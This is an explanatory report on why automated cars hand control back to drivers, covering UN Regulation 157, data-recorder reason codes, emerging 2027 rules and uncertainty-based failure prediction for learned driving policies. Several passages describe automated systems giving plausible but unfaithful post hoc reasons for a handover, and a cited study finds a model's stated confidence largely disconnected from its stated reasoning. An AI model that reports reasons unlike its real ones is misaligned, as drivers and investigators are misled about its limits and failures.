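# Explaining why an autonomous system hands control back to a human

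## What it means for a system to hand control back

A takeover request is a signal from an automated vehicle that a person must resume control. The request goes to the driver in a car, the pilot in an aircraft, and remote staff for some driverless taxis. Regulations also use the term "transition demand", and some research papers use "request to intervene". The request may come with a reason, which can be a full sentence or just a dashboard icon.

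Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while its driver watches a film. This is *level 3 automation*, in which the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. The set conditions (road type, speed, weather and so on) make up the car's *operational design domain*. This car's domain includes dry motorways with clear lane markings but excludes roadworks. Ten seconds before the car reaches roadworks, the film stops, a chime sounds and the message "Roadworks ahead. Take over." appears. The driver looks up, finds the wheel, glances at the mirror and starts steering four seconds after the chime.

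The ten seconds are the *time budget*, which runs from the request to the point where the system can no longer cope. The four seconds are the *takeover time*, from the request to the person's first deliberate control input. What remains is the *takeover buffer*:

takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time = 10 s − 4 s = 6 s

At 120 km/h the car covers about 33 metres each second, so the driver has used about 130 metres of road and has 200 left before the cones. These figures are invented, but the same subtraction applies to any handover, and a negative result means the car would reach the hazard before the driver is ready. For that case the car needs a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which is what it does by itself if nobody takes over, usually a controlled stop.

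Takeover time ends when the driver's hands respond, so even a driver who responds within a six-second buffer may not know that a lorry is alongside or that the left lane is about to close. Knowing these things is part of *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. A stated reason for the handover might help a driver who responds quickly but has poor situation awareness, or it might waste a second of reading.

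The *trigger* is the condition or computed value that caused the car to make the request when it did. In a car that follows written rules, the trigger might be a map entry marking these roadworks. If much of the driving instead comes from a *learned policy*, a controller whose behaviour comes from training on data, the trigger may be a measure of the policy's own uncertainty crossing a threshold. That uncertainty is *aleatoric* if it comes from the scene itself and more training data would not remove it, as when spray from the lorry hides the lane markings. It is *epistemic* if it comes from what the model has not learned and more data could reduce it, as when the cones stand in a pattern unlike anything in the training set. The driver gets the same chime and message in all of these cases.

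### Who watches the road

The engineering society SAE defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. Only three matter much at present, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026). At level 2, the car can keep its lane and brake at the same time, but the driver must stay attentive and be able to step in. At level 3, the driver may turn away from the traffic in certain situations, provided they can resume driving when asked with enough lead time. At level 4, the car needs no driver within its area of operation, and the people inside are passengers.

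In principle, a handover at level 2 does not surprise the driver, who is already watching the road. Level 3 allows the driver to look away, so some requests will reach a driver who does not know what is outside the car, and the lead time gives that driver a chance to find out. At level 4 the car does not ask its passengers to take over. If it gets stuck, the request can go to a *remote operator*, a person outside the vehicle who advises it or controls it over a data link. The remote operator may know even less about the scene than a driver looking up from a film.

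Level 3 and level 4 systems differ more in how they are used than in how they are engineered. Christoph Stiller, a self-driving researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, told the Pforzheimer-Zeitung that the two are about equally demanding technically. Level 3 comes from carmakers whose customers drive their own cars, while level 4 comes from robotaxi companies working mostly in large cities. Stiller said that nearly every maker fits cameras, radar and laser sensors from level 3 upwards, and that a planning module processes the measurements with the help of AI and decides how to drive.

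### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Level 3 has become scarce for private buyers. In Germany, both makers that offered it have dropped it from their new models. Mercedes sold Drive Pilot in the S-Class and the EQS for between 5,000 and 9,000 euros. It let the driver watch videos or play games, but only within a very small operational design domain. 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese technology report, lists the conditions as congested stretches of motorway, clear daytime weather, roads with high-precision maps and a top speed of 64 km/h. Neither the new S-Class, launched in January 2026, nor the revised EQS has the system. Jörg Burzer, the company's technology chief, said Mercedes now plans to improve its level 2 systems and then go straight to level 4, with production cars some time after 2030.

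BMW offered level 3 in the 7 Series for a while but dropped it when it updated the car, probably because too few customers wanted a system that worked only at low speeds, the Pforzheimer-Zeitung suggests. Stellantis declared its own level 3 system ready for deployment in February 2025 but shelved it before selling it because of cost, technical difficulty and doubtful demand, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

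China is moving the other way, though slowly and not yet for private customers. In October 2026, an industry ministry official said that Changan and BAIC had received conditional permits for level 3 cars in December 2025 and that a second round of pilots was under way, according to 经济参考报's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026). Designated fleet operators run the cars, and the public can try them only by hailing a ride. One model is limited to congested roads such as Chongqing's inner ring expressway at up to 50 km/h, and the other to set roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. These details come from 新浪汽车's *工信部公布首批L3级自动驾驶车型准入许可，两款车暂不面向个人销售* (2026), an article generated from social media posts, so they deserve some caution. A mandatory national safety standard takes effect on 1 July 2027, but the research firm Counterpoint expects private sales to be another two to three years away, according to 财闻's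 *机构：预计L3自动驾驶面向个人市场的开放，还将耗时2至3年* (2026).

Japan had the earliest level 3 car, Honda's Legend saloon of 2021. Honda describes itself as the first maker to put the technology into practical use, and S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Honda to commence leasing Legend sedan featuring Level 3 autonomy* dates the first leases to 5 March of that year, some months before Drive Pilot won its German approval. Honda also promised eyes-off driving in its later 0 Series saloon and SUV but has cancelled them, according to Gear Patrol's *Honda Just Killed Off Three Highly Anticipated Cars*. Japanese carmakers now plan "Level 2++" for fiscal 2027, according to Ziegler (2026), *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++ in Japan*. This is a marketing label for cars that do most of the driving under a driver's supervision.

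In the United States, Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot in Nevada and California in 2023 for $2,500 a year, but has since withdrawn it there too. Two level 2 systems replace it. One drives from door to door in cities while the driver keeps both hands on the wheel. The other, due in spring 2027, allows hands-free driving on approved highways at up to 85 mph (137 km/h), according to DeMattia in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*.

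Handovers are continuing even as level 3 goes away. The new level 2 systems work at higher speeds and on many more roads than Drive Pilot did, and they still return control to the driver. They differ from level 3 in what the driver is supposed to be doing at the time. They also depend more on machine learning. 快科技 describes an industry-wide shift from explicitly programmed assistance to models that produce driving actions directly from sensor data. In such a car, there may be no written rule that explains to the driver why the system returned control.

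### Why the person is badly placed to take over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this difficulty, predates all of these cars and deals with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. In these settings, designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. One of those tasks is taking over when something goes wrong, but the automation has removed the daily work that would have kept the operator good at it.

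Some parts of the argument apply to driving better than others. One part concerns manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with few actions and no overshoot, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. The skill of judging how much to adjust and when fades without use, so an expert who has spent months watching a machine may have become a novice again. Bainbridge argues that the operator needs above-average skill and a lighter workload than usual during a takeover, because the process is usually already going wrong.

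A person taking over also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators in manually run plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up a set of predictions and half-made decisions more than a list of readings. Someone who must act at once has none of these and can act "only … on the basis of minimum information".

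Bainbridge also cites vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Faults can also be hard to notice, because an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it is beyond correction. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

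The analogy between a plant operator and a driver is probably weakest on the loss of manual skill, at least for the level 3 cars sold so far. Drivers whose cars took over only in slow traffic still drove by hand on every open road, though drivers will get less practice as the systems cover more of each journey. The point about current knowledge applies more strongly to the driver than to the plant operator, because the driver doesn't get a quarter of an hour to settle in before reaching the cones. The vigilance findings apply most strongly to level 2, where the rules require the kind of watching that people do badly. In principle, a level 2 handover should not surprise the driver, but that assumes the driver is paying attention.

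Bainbridge also considered how fast a failure unfolds. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down, but an aircraft cannot shut down in flight. Failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response. Where none is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the process at all. A car falls between these cases. It can stop, so a minimal risk manoeuvre is always available in principle, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is itself a hazard.

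### Three questions about a handover

A handover raises three questions: what triggered it, what the person learned about the reason, and whether that reason was the trigger. These are easy to confuse because in a simple system one fact answers all three. For example, a map entry for roadworks triggers the request, and the message reads "Roadworks ahead".

The reason a system gives for handing back control can differ from the actual cause when the trigger is a number inside a learned policy. For example, low evening sun on a motorway washes out the lane markings, the policy's uncertainty rises past its threshold, and the system asks the driver to take over. A separate program that composes the message finds cones in the camera image and displays "Roadworks ahead". The driver sees the roadworks and accepts the explanation. But the system would not have made the request for the roadworks alone,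 and the low sun would have triggered it even on an empty road.

The message in that story is a *post hoc explanation*, meaning that a separate process produced it after the decision was made. It is also a *plausible explanation*, one that people find convincing whether or not it is right about the cause. It is not a *faithful explanation*, which would report what actually caused the decision. A post hoc explanation can still be faithful if the process that produces it has good access to the process that made the decision. A faithful explanation can be implausible or useless, like a display reading "uncertainty 0.83". Researchers have ways to test faithfulness, but the driver's opinion of the message is not a valid test, because the driver can see only the road and the screen.

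This also limits what a driving experiment can establish. If the experimenter places the roadworks and writes the message, the study can show whether the message helps the driver, but not whether a real system's software would have produced a true message.

A message at a handover doesn't always give a reason. Bainbridge reports that a computer can advise an operator about underlying causes, relative importance, the actions available, and how to carry them out. "Roadworks ahead" is advice about a cause. "Move to the right lane" is advice about an action, which can be good or bad, but faithfulness doesn't apply to it. Bainbridge also warns that operators' reactions are slower and less integrated when they follow advice than when they work out the actions themselves. This matters for a driver who has six seconds to respond, whether the message is true or false.

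### Who the reason is for

How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on who is asking. A driver who is taking over needs to know where to look and what to do. "Roadworks ahead" is a good message for that driver even if the system handed back control because low sun hid the lane markings, since the driver must still steer around the cones. A faithful message such as "lane markings not visible" might be less helpful.

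The next day, the same driver uses the message to predict when the car will need help. People learn from experience when their car can cope, so someone who has read "Roadworks ahead" will expect trouble at roadworks. If the car actually handed back control because of the setting sun, that driver will settle down to watch a film on a clear road into the sun and be unprepared for the next request. Here the unfaithful reason does harm, and being convincing makes it more harmful because the driver relies on it.

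An investigator, who may arrive after a crash, has plenty of time and can use numbers that would not help a driver. Bainbridge anticipated part of this need when she argued that, if people are to check a computer's decisions, the computer must reach them by methods a person can follow. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace the steps. For the investigator, the message on the screen is evidence of what the driver read, but the cause has to come from the values the system recorded at the moment of the request. If the program that composed the message also wrote the log entry, the log only repeats the message and does not show what triggered the request.

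## Handovers triggered by written rules

The law largely determines when and how a level 3 car must hand back control. The main text is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems keep the car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without driver input. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

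The original version of *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covered only passenger cars at up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, but a car may go above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

### What forces a takeover request

Under Regulation 157, the system must recognise every situation in which it needs to return control, and the carmaker must declare the types of these situations when it applies for approval. In principle, the carmaker has therefore written down each kind of trigger before the car reaches the road.

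Some triggers concern the road and the car. The driver can switch the system on only if the road type, weather and infrastructure allow it, and the system must issue a takeover request immediately if any of these conditions stops holding. This makes the operational design domain a legal rule. The system must also issue a request as soon as it detects a failure that leaves it unable to meet the regulation. The data recorder has to be working too, so a car whose recorder breaks must hand back control even if it is driving normally.

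Other triggers concern the driver. The system must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt. Judging whether a seated driver could take over is harder. The system checks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. If fewer than two of these signs have confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds, the system must treat the driver as unavailable and start a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without an appropriate response, the system must issue a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep could therefore show no sign of being awake for 45 seconds before the request comes.

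Drivers can also trigger a handover request by pressing the brake or accelerator past a threshold or by switching on an indicator. They presumably already know the reason, unless they touched the control by accident.

The regulation separates planned from unplanned events on the road. A planned event, such as the motorway exit on the car's route, is one the system knows about in advance, often from the moment the driver switches the system on. An unplanned event is one the system does not know about in advance, although events of its kind are very likely to happen. The regulation's examples are road construction, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry.

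Whether an event is planned or unplanned determines how early the system must request a handover. For a planned event, it must issue the request early enough that the car can stop by itself before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the event. The regulation lists road construction as unplanned, but roadworks that were already on the car's map when the driver switched the system on seem to meet the definition of a planned event.

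### From the request to a standstill

If the driver does not respond to a handover request, paragraph 5.4 of the regulation allows the car to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the request. This does not guarantee that the hazard is ten seconds away. Under paragraph 5.5, the car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre.

The timeline below applies these rules to a car travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) whose driver never responds, assuming the car keeps its speed for the full ten seconds and then brakes at the 4 m/s² limit.

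| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both; stops the film on its own screen; keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel | 133 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre, switches on the hazard lights and makes the signal more urgent | 333 m |
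| About 18 s | Reaches a standstill and switches the system off until the next engine start | 472 m |

The last row follows from the speed and the braking limit:

stopping time = 33.3 ÷ 4 = 8.3 s

stopping distance = 33.3² ÷ (2 × 4) = 139 m

On these assumptions, the car must request a handover at least 472 metres before a planned event, or about 14 seconds at 120 km/h. The regulation lets the car slow down while it waits for the driver, which would shorten the distance. The car in this report's opening example gave ten seconds' notice of roadworks. If those roadworks counted as a planned event and the car kept its speed, ten seconds would be too short, because the car could not begin its stop until it reached the cones.

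An unplanned event can leave much less time. A system with a declared top speed of 120 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 130 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 3.9 seconds at that speed. If the sensors only just meet this minimum and a stationary lorry blocks the lane, the driver's time budget runs out before the warning has to escalate. Braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 111 of the 130 metres to stop, so it must start braking within about half a second and cannot wait for the driver.

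For this reason the regulation makes the car responsible for stopping. It must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any operating speed, and if a collision is imminent it must brake as hard as necessary or steer around the obstacle. In such a case, the driver may receive the takeover request while the car is already braking.

After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may begin its minimal risk manoeuvre without the ten-second wait. In every case it should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or, if it cannot change lanes, the lane it is in.

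A driver can end the sequence before then by steering, or by braking or accelerating with hands on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, which means looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or facing the driving task. A camera can check these things, but they are only the first step towards situation awareness.

### The reason on the screen and the reason in the recorder

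Regulation 157 requires the car to tell the driver to take over, but mostly does not require it to say why. The instruction must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel, and the carmaker may add explanatory text or warning symbols. Failures, such as the loss of a sensor, are a partial exception because the car must give at least a visual signal that something is broken. If the car hands over control because of fog, the driver may see only the picture of the hands and wheel.

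The data recorder, by contrast, must always store a reason. The current text has eight codes for a takeover request.

| Reason code | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Planned event | Something the system knew about in advance, such as the exit on the route |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, emergency vehicles, missing lane markings, a fallen load and similar events |
| Driver unavailable | Too few signs that the driver could take over |
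| Driver not present or unbuckled | An empty seat or an open seat belt |
| System failure | A fault in the automated system |
| Override by braking | The driver pressed the brake |
| Override by accelerating | The driver pressed the accelerator |
| Indicator | The driver switched on a direction indicator |

Five of the eight codes describe the driver, and these come close to fully explaining the handover. "Unplanned event" explains much less because it covers both missing lane markings and roadworks. In the earlier low-sun example, the recorder would presumably store the same code whichever of the two was the trigger.

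An investigator can infer from this code that the system did not record a fault or the driver as the cause of the request. The entry also includes the date, the time and the software version, and other entries show whether the driver switched the system off, whether the car began a minimal risk manoeuvre and whether it detected a collision. But the required entries do not show what the system detected, how far away it was or what text the driver read. The code is faithful in the sense that it is true, but mainly because it is so broad.

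Each of the recorder's timestamps may also be wrong by up to one second in either direction. A takeover time calculated from two entries could therefore be wrong by up to two seconds, which is half of a four-second takeover. If the clock is fast or slow by a constant amount, the errors cancel out. A smaller gap is that the recorder has codes for drivers who take over by using the off switch, steering, accelerating or braking, but none for a driver who ends the request by taking hold of the wheel and looking at the road.

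Carmakers can record more than these minimum requirements. The carmaker's declaration of the situations that lead to a request also gives an investigator a list of possible causes. The scheme suits a learned policy poorly, however, because it has no code for uncertainty. If uncertainty triggered a request, the recorder would probably store "unplanned event", the same code as for fog or a fallen load.

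### The rules due in 2027

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved its first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules are in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), UN Regulation 185 is for places that approve cars before sale, such as the European Union and Japan, where it will be binding. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China, and each must decide whether and how to adopt it in domestic law. A country that finds it cannot do so is expected to explain why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

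Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, so the regulation can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News expected the new rules to take effect after about a month. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

The new texts rely less than Regulation 157 on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on audits, monitoring of cars in use and a *safety case*, according to committee minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A safety case is the manufacturer's documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Fixed limits such as four seconds and ten seconds are more typical of the older approach.

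The texts distinguish systems that need a *fallback user*, a person who must resume control on request, from systems that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vendor AUTOCRYPT, a system that needs a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it transfers control, and must bring the car to a safe state if the person is missing or does not respond. Regulation 157 already contains a version of both requirements.

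The change to data recording may matter more for explaining handovers. A proposed amendment to the global text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. The working party adopted a revised version of this amendment in May 2026. In the low-sun example, the images would show the investigator the glare and the cones, but not which of the two raised the policy's uncertainty. They might also miss the moment of the request. If the triggering event is a crash, a request made ten seconds before the impact would fall outside the recording.

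Sandhu and colleagues also mention the framework's assumption that a car's software does not keep learning while the car is in use. This could help investigators, because the version that issued a request should stay the same until the next update, and an engineer could in principle rerun it on recorded data. Their list of events that manufacturers must report includes collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain, but does not mention ordinary takeover requests.

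Some details are not yet settled. Under a draft covered in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a handover would count as a suitable response when a road-safety officer gives the car instructions. The working party has scheduled the guidance for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, covers level 3 and level 4 systems. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

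Under the Chinese standard, a level 3 car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the user does not take over. It must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Regulation 157 requires cars to be able to change lanes only if they can go faster than 60 km/h.

Level 3 systems in China must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over, according to 北京商报's *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (2026). Manufacturers must tell users about the system's abilities, its limits and when the user's role changes. They can do so in the manual, on a website or on the car's display. This advance explanation might help a driver predict that the car will hand back control in heavy rain, but it does not show what triggered a particular request.

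In September 2026, China's highest court authorised courts to order manufacturers and other data holders to produce true and complete event records when these are necessary to establish the cause of a crash, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide compiled with the help of language models. Such an order can reveal only what the car recorded.

### Cars outside these rules

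Regulation 157's ten-second wait and reason codes do not apply to level 2 cars. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a separate text on driver assistance, covers those. At level 2 the driver remains responsible throughout, so a system can disengage with almost no notice and still be working as designed.

In June 2022, NHTSA published an analysis of 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. Even if a driver needs only two seconds to take over, the takeover buffer is negative, so in practice these drivers had no handover. NHTSA also found that, where video was available, the scene ahead would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before the crash, so the drivers had time to act, but only if they were watching the road. These findings do not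 establish why Autopilot switched off when it did, or that switching off caused the crashes.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies that tested self-driving cars to file annual disengagement reports, in which the companies themselves described what caused each disengagement. A *disengagement* is a switch from automated to manual driving during a road test, either because the system detected a failure or because the test driver had to step in for safety.

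The descriptions were often short and general. Waymo, the robotaxi company, sorted many of its disengagements in the late 2010s into categories such as "perception discrepancy", "software discrepancy" and "unwanted maneuver of the vehicle". *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) analysed the reports from 2014 to 2017. It called the data fragmented and pointed to shortcomings in the state's rules. Researchers have also used the reports to estimate takeover times.

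Waymo's categories and the UN's reason codes are vague in different ways. The UN's "unplanned event" refers to something outside the car without identifying it. Waymo's "perception discrepancy" identifies a part of the system but not what that part got wrong, and its "unwanted maneuver" describes only the car's behaviour. To explain a handover caused by low sun, a record would need to include both the glare and its effect on the system's detection of lane markings.

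## Handovers triggered by a learned policy's uncertainty

A learned policy produces a steering command for every camera image, including images unlike anything in its training data, and the command doesn't show how reliable it is. To request a takeover when the policy is uncertain, the software needs a separate uncertainty score that rises when the command is likely to be wrong, and a threshold that triggers the request. Engineers can compute the score from the policy or train another network to predict failure.

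### Measuring a policy's uncertainty

A network that chooses between options usually assigns each one a probability, so the simplest measure of uncertainty is how far the highest probability falls below 1. This measure requires only the network's normal output, but training shapes the probabilities only for scenes like those in the training set, so the network may still give one option a probability of 0.99 in an unfamiliar scene. Other methods therefore compare the output with something else.

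An *ensemble* is a group of networks, each trained on a different random sample of the same data. Their outputs roughly agree on familiar roads. On unfamiliar roads they extrapolate differently, so the spread of their outputs indicates how poorly the training data determined the answer. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) used this method for robot arms, averaging the variances across the ensemble of each part of the movement command. The drawback is that five networks need about five times as much computing as one.

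*Dropout* produces a similar spread with a single network. The software runs the same image through the network many times, switching off a different random subset of the network's units on each pass, and measures how much the output varies. This avoids training several networks, but the repeated passes still take time while the car is moving.

Another method stores the network's internal representations of its training images and measures how far a new image's representation lies from them. This detects novelty, but something novel can be harmless, such as a lorry painted with zebra stripes. *VLA Handover* (2026), which deals with a robot that passes control to a larger model on a server, notes that uncertainty scores also rise in harmless new situations.

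*Conformal prediction* turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers. The developer first collects N examples with known correct answers and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct answer. For a tolerated error rate ε, the cutoff q is the k-th smallest score, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

In a new scene, the set contains every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used 400 examples. With ε = 0.15, k is 341. If the 341st score, q, is 0.7, the threshold is 0.3. The system can act if the set contains only "left", but it has a reason to ask if the set also contains "straight on".

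Averaged over many scenes, the set contains the correct answer at least 85% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are poor, because a poor model produces larger sets. The guarantee does not apply to any particular scene, and it requires new scenes to come from the same distribution as the 400 examples.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

An ensemble can also show which kind of uncertainty is present. The split uses *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, the entropy in bits is

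H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even choice. If M networks give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, and p̄ is their average, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total predictive entropy. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions and estimates the aleatoric part. The second term, I, is the *mutual information* between the answer and the choice of network. It measures how much the networks' predictions differ and estimates the epistemic part.

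Suppose five networks each give a probability that the lane ahead bends left.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.5, 0.02, 0.01 |
| Average output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Entropy of each network | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.08, 0.14, 1, 0.14, 0.08 |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 1 bit | 0.29 bit |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 | 0.71 bit |

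Spray over the lane markings might produce case A, since the image would give every network little information. A strange pattern of cones might produce case B, where four of the networks make near-certain predictions that conflict. A system with a threshold on total entropy would treat the two scenes identically.

However, the labels depend on how the ensemble behaves. If all five networks have learned to output 0.5 for anything strange, their uncertainty about an unfamiliar scene will look aleatoric. If all five wrongly output 0.99 when the lane bends right, the total entropy is only 0.08 bit and the mutual information is zero. Networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake, and neither term will reveal it.

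Variance can replace entropy for continuous quantities such as a steering angle. The total variance is the average of the variances of the individual networks' predictions plus the variance among their mean predictions. The novelty score in *ThriftyDAgger* resembles the second term.

### Uncertainty in recent driving models

Newer driving software often uses an *end-to-end* model, a single network that turns sensor data into a planned path. A related design, the *vision-language-action model* (VLA), turns images and text into actions. Neither was designed around a yes-or-no output like the one in the lane example.

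One way to estimate a driving policy's uncertainty is to generate many paths and measure their spread. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) did this with a diffusion model, which turns each sample of random noise into a different plausible path. A simple rule based on the spread raised the car's driving score in a simulator by 1.7%, a small gain. The rule changed how the car drove but did not hand control to a person.

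Some VLAs produce actions as tokens, the same kind of units that language models use for text, and assign each token a probability. *INSIGHT* (2025) trained small classifiers on these probabilities to predict when a robot should ask for help. Changes in uncertainty over time predicted the need for help far better than a single score for the whole sequence. *VLAConf* (2026) points out that VLAs that generate continuous movements have no comparable probabilities, so it estimates the chance of success from the model's internal representations instead.

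A model's confidence should also be reliable during a task. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) trained the estimate of success at each step to match the estimate at the next step, and the last estimate to match the actual outcome. After this training, even the probabilities of single actions gave competitive uncertainty estimates. *CalVLA* (2026) trained the policy's own confidence on task outcomes. This confidence then distinguished failures from successes better than several comparison methods did, but the policy completed fewer tasks on average.

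A seemingly easy alternative is to ask the model to state its confidence in words. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested how much this stated confidence depends on the reasoning written before it. For one vision-language model, changing parts of the written reasoning left its confidence in what it saw almost unchanged in roughly two thirds of cases. Training meant to improve calibration slightly weakened the connection between reasoning and confidence. A takeover request triggered by such a statement would be based on a number that has little to do with the model's description of the scene.

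### Predicting failure directly

A separate network can learn to predict a driving model's failures from examples. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, split about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal sets. They trained a driving model on the first set and ran it on the second, counting a failure wherever its steering or speed differed too much from the human driver's. The limits ranged from 5 degrees and 2 km/h to 10 degrees and 5 km/h. They then trained a second network to predict whether the driving model would fail within the next two seconds, and used the third set for testing.

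In the test, the system handed the scenes with the highest predicted risk to the human. When the human did a quarter of the driving, this improved safety by 19% under the strictest limits and 154% under the loosest, compared with calling the driver at regular intervals. It also did better than choosing handovers by dropout uncertainty. But the test treated the human's recorded driving as correct, so every handover counted as an instant success. If the driver needs four seconds to take over, as in this report's opening example, a two-second warning would come two seconds too late.

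Networks trained on records of test drives gave longer warnings. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network on data from the ten seconds before each disengagement of BMW research cars. The network used the car's state, such as its speed, and the number of objects detected to predict failures up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy. The follow-up, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), added camera images, which helped identify difficult places such as crowded intersections several seconds in advance. Accuracy rose to more than 85% at seven seconds, with a false positive rate of 20%.

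Seven seconds would leave the same driver a three-second buffer. The false positive rate is a bigger problem. An hour of driving contains about 514 seven-second periods, and the system would flag about 100 of them if the rate held for an hour in which nothing went wrong.

The labels are also imperfect, because a test driver may have stepped in when the car would have coped. The network can only recognise kinds of situation that have already caused trouble, according to TUM's press release *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*. It quotes Eckehard Steinbach, who led the group, as saying "we completely ignore what the car thinks". The method therefore works with any self-driving system, but its alert doesn't show what went wrong inside the policy. Hecker and colleagues also found it hard to work out why their network had flagged a scene, and suggested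 that a short reason, such as the road getting too narrow, would confuse the driver less.

More recent monitors check the planned path before the car follows it. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) drew the path on the front camera image and had a vision-language model classify it as safe or unsafe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. Used directly, one model flagged only 4.6% of the unsafe paths.

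The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state and applied conformal prediction to its scores. They set separate cutoffs for safe and unsafe paths, since unsafe ones were rarer, and gave more weight to calibration scenes that resembled the current one. The monitor now flagged 89.6% of the unsafe paths, close to the 90% target, but also 51.8% of the safe ones. In their simulator test, where about one frame in six was unsafe, only a quarter of the alarms were correct. Unsafe frames are much rarer on real roads, so the share of correct alarms would be far lower there. The 2.5-second horizon also suits automatic braking better than alerting an inattentive driver.

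Some monitors check a learned policy's output against a written rule instead of estimating a probability. *AURA* (2026), a navigation system for city streets, projects the policy's planned path onto the camera image and flags a takeover if more than 10% of the path overlaps obstacles or other impassable areas. The rule makes the reason for a takeover obvious.

### Policies that learn when to ask

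Some systems learn or calibrate when to ask for help along with the task. *ThriftyDAgger* uses imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying a person. The robot hands over control if its state is too novel, as measured by the ensemble, or too risky. Risk is 1 minus a learned estimate of the chance of completing the task. The risk criterion covers familiar but difficult situations, such as fitting a ring over a peg.

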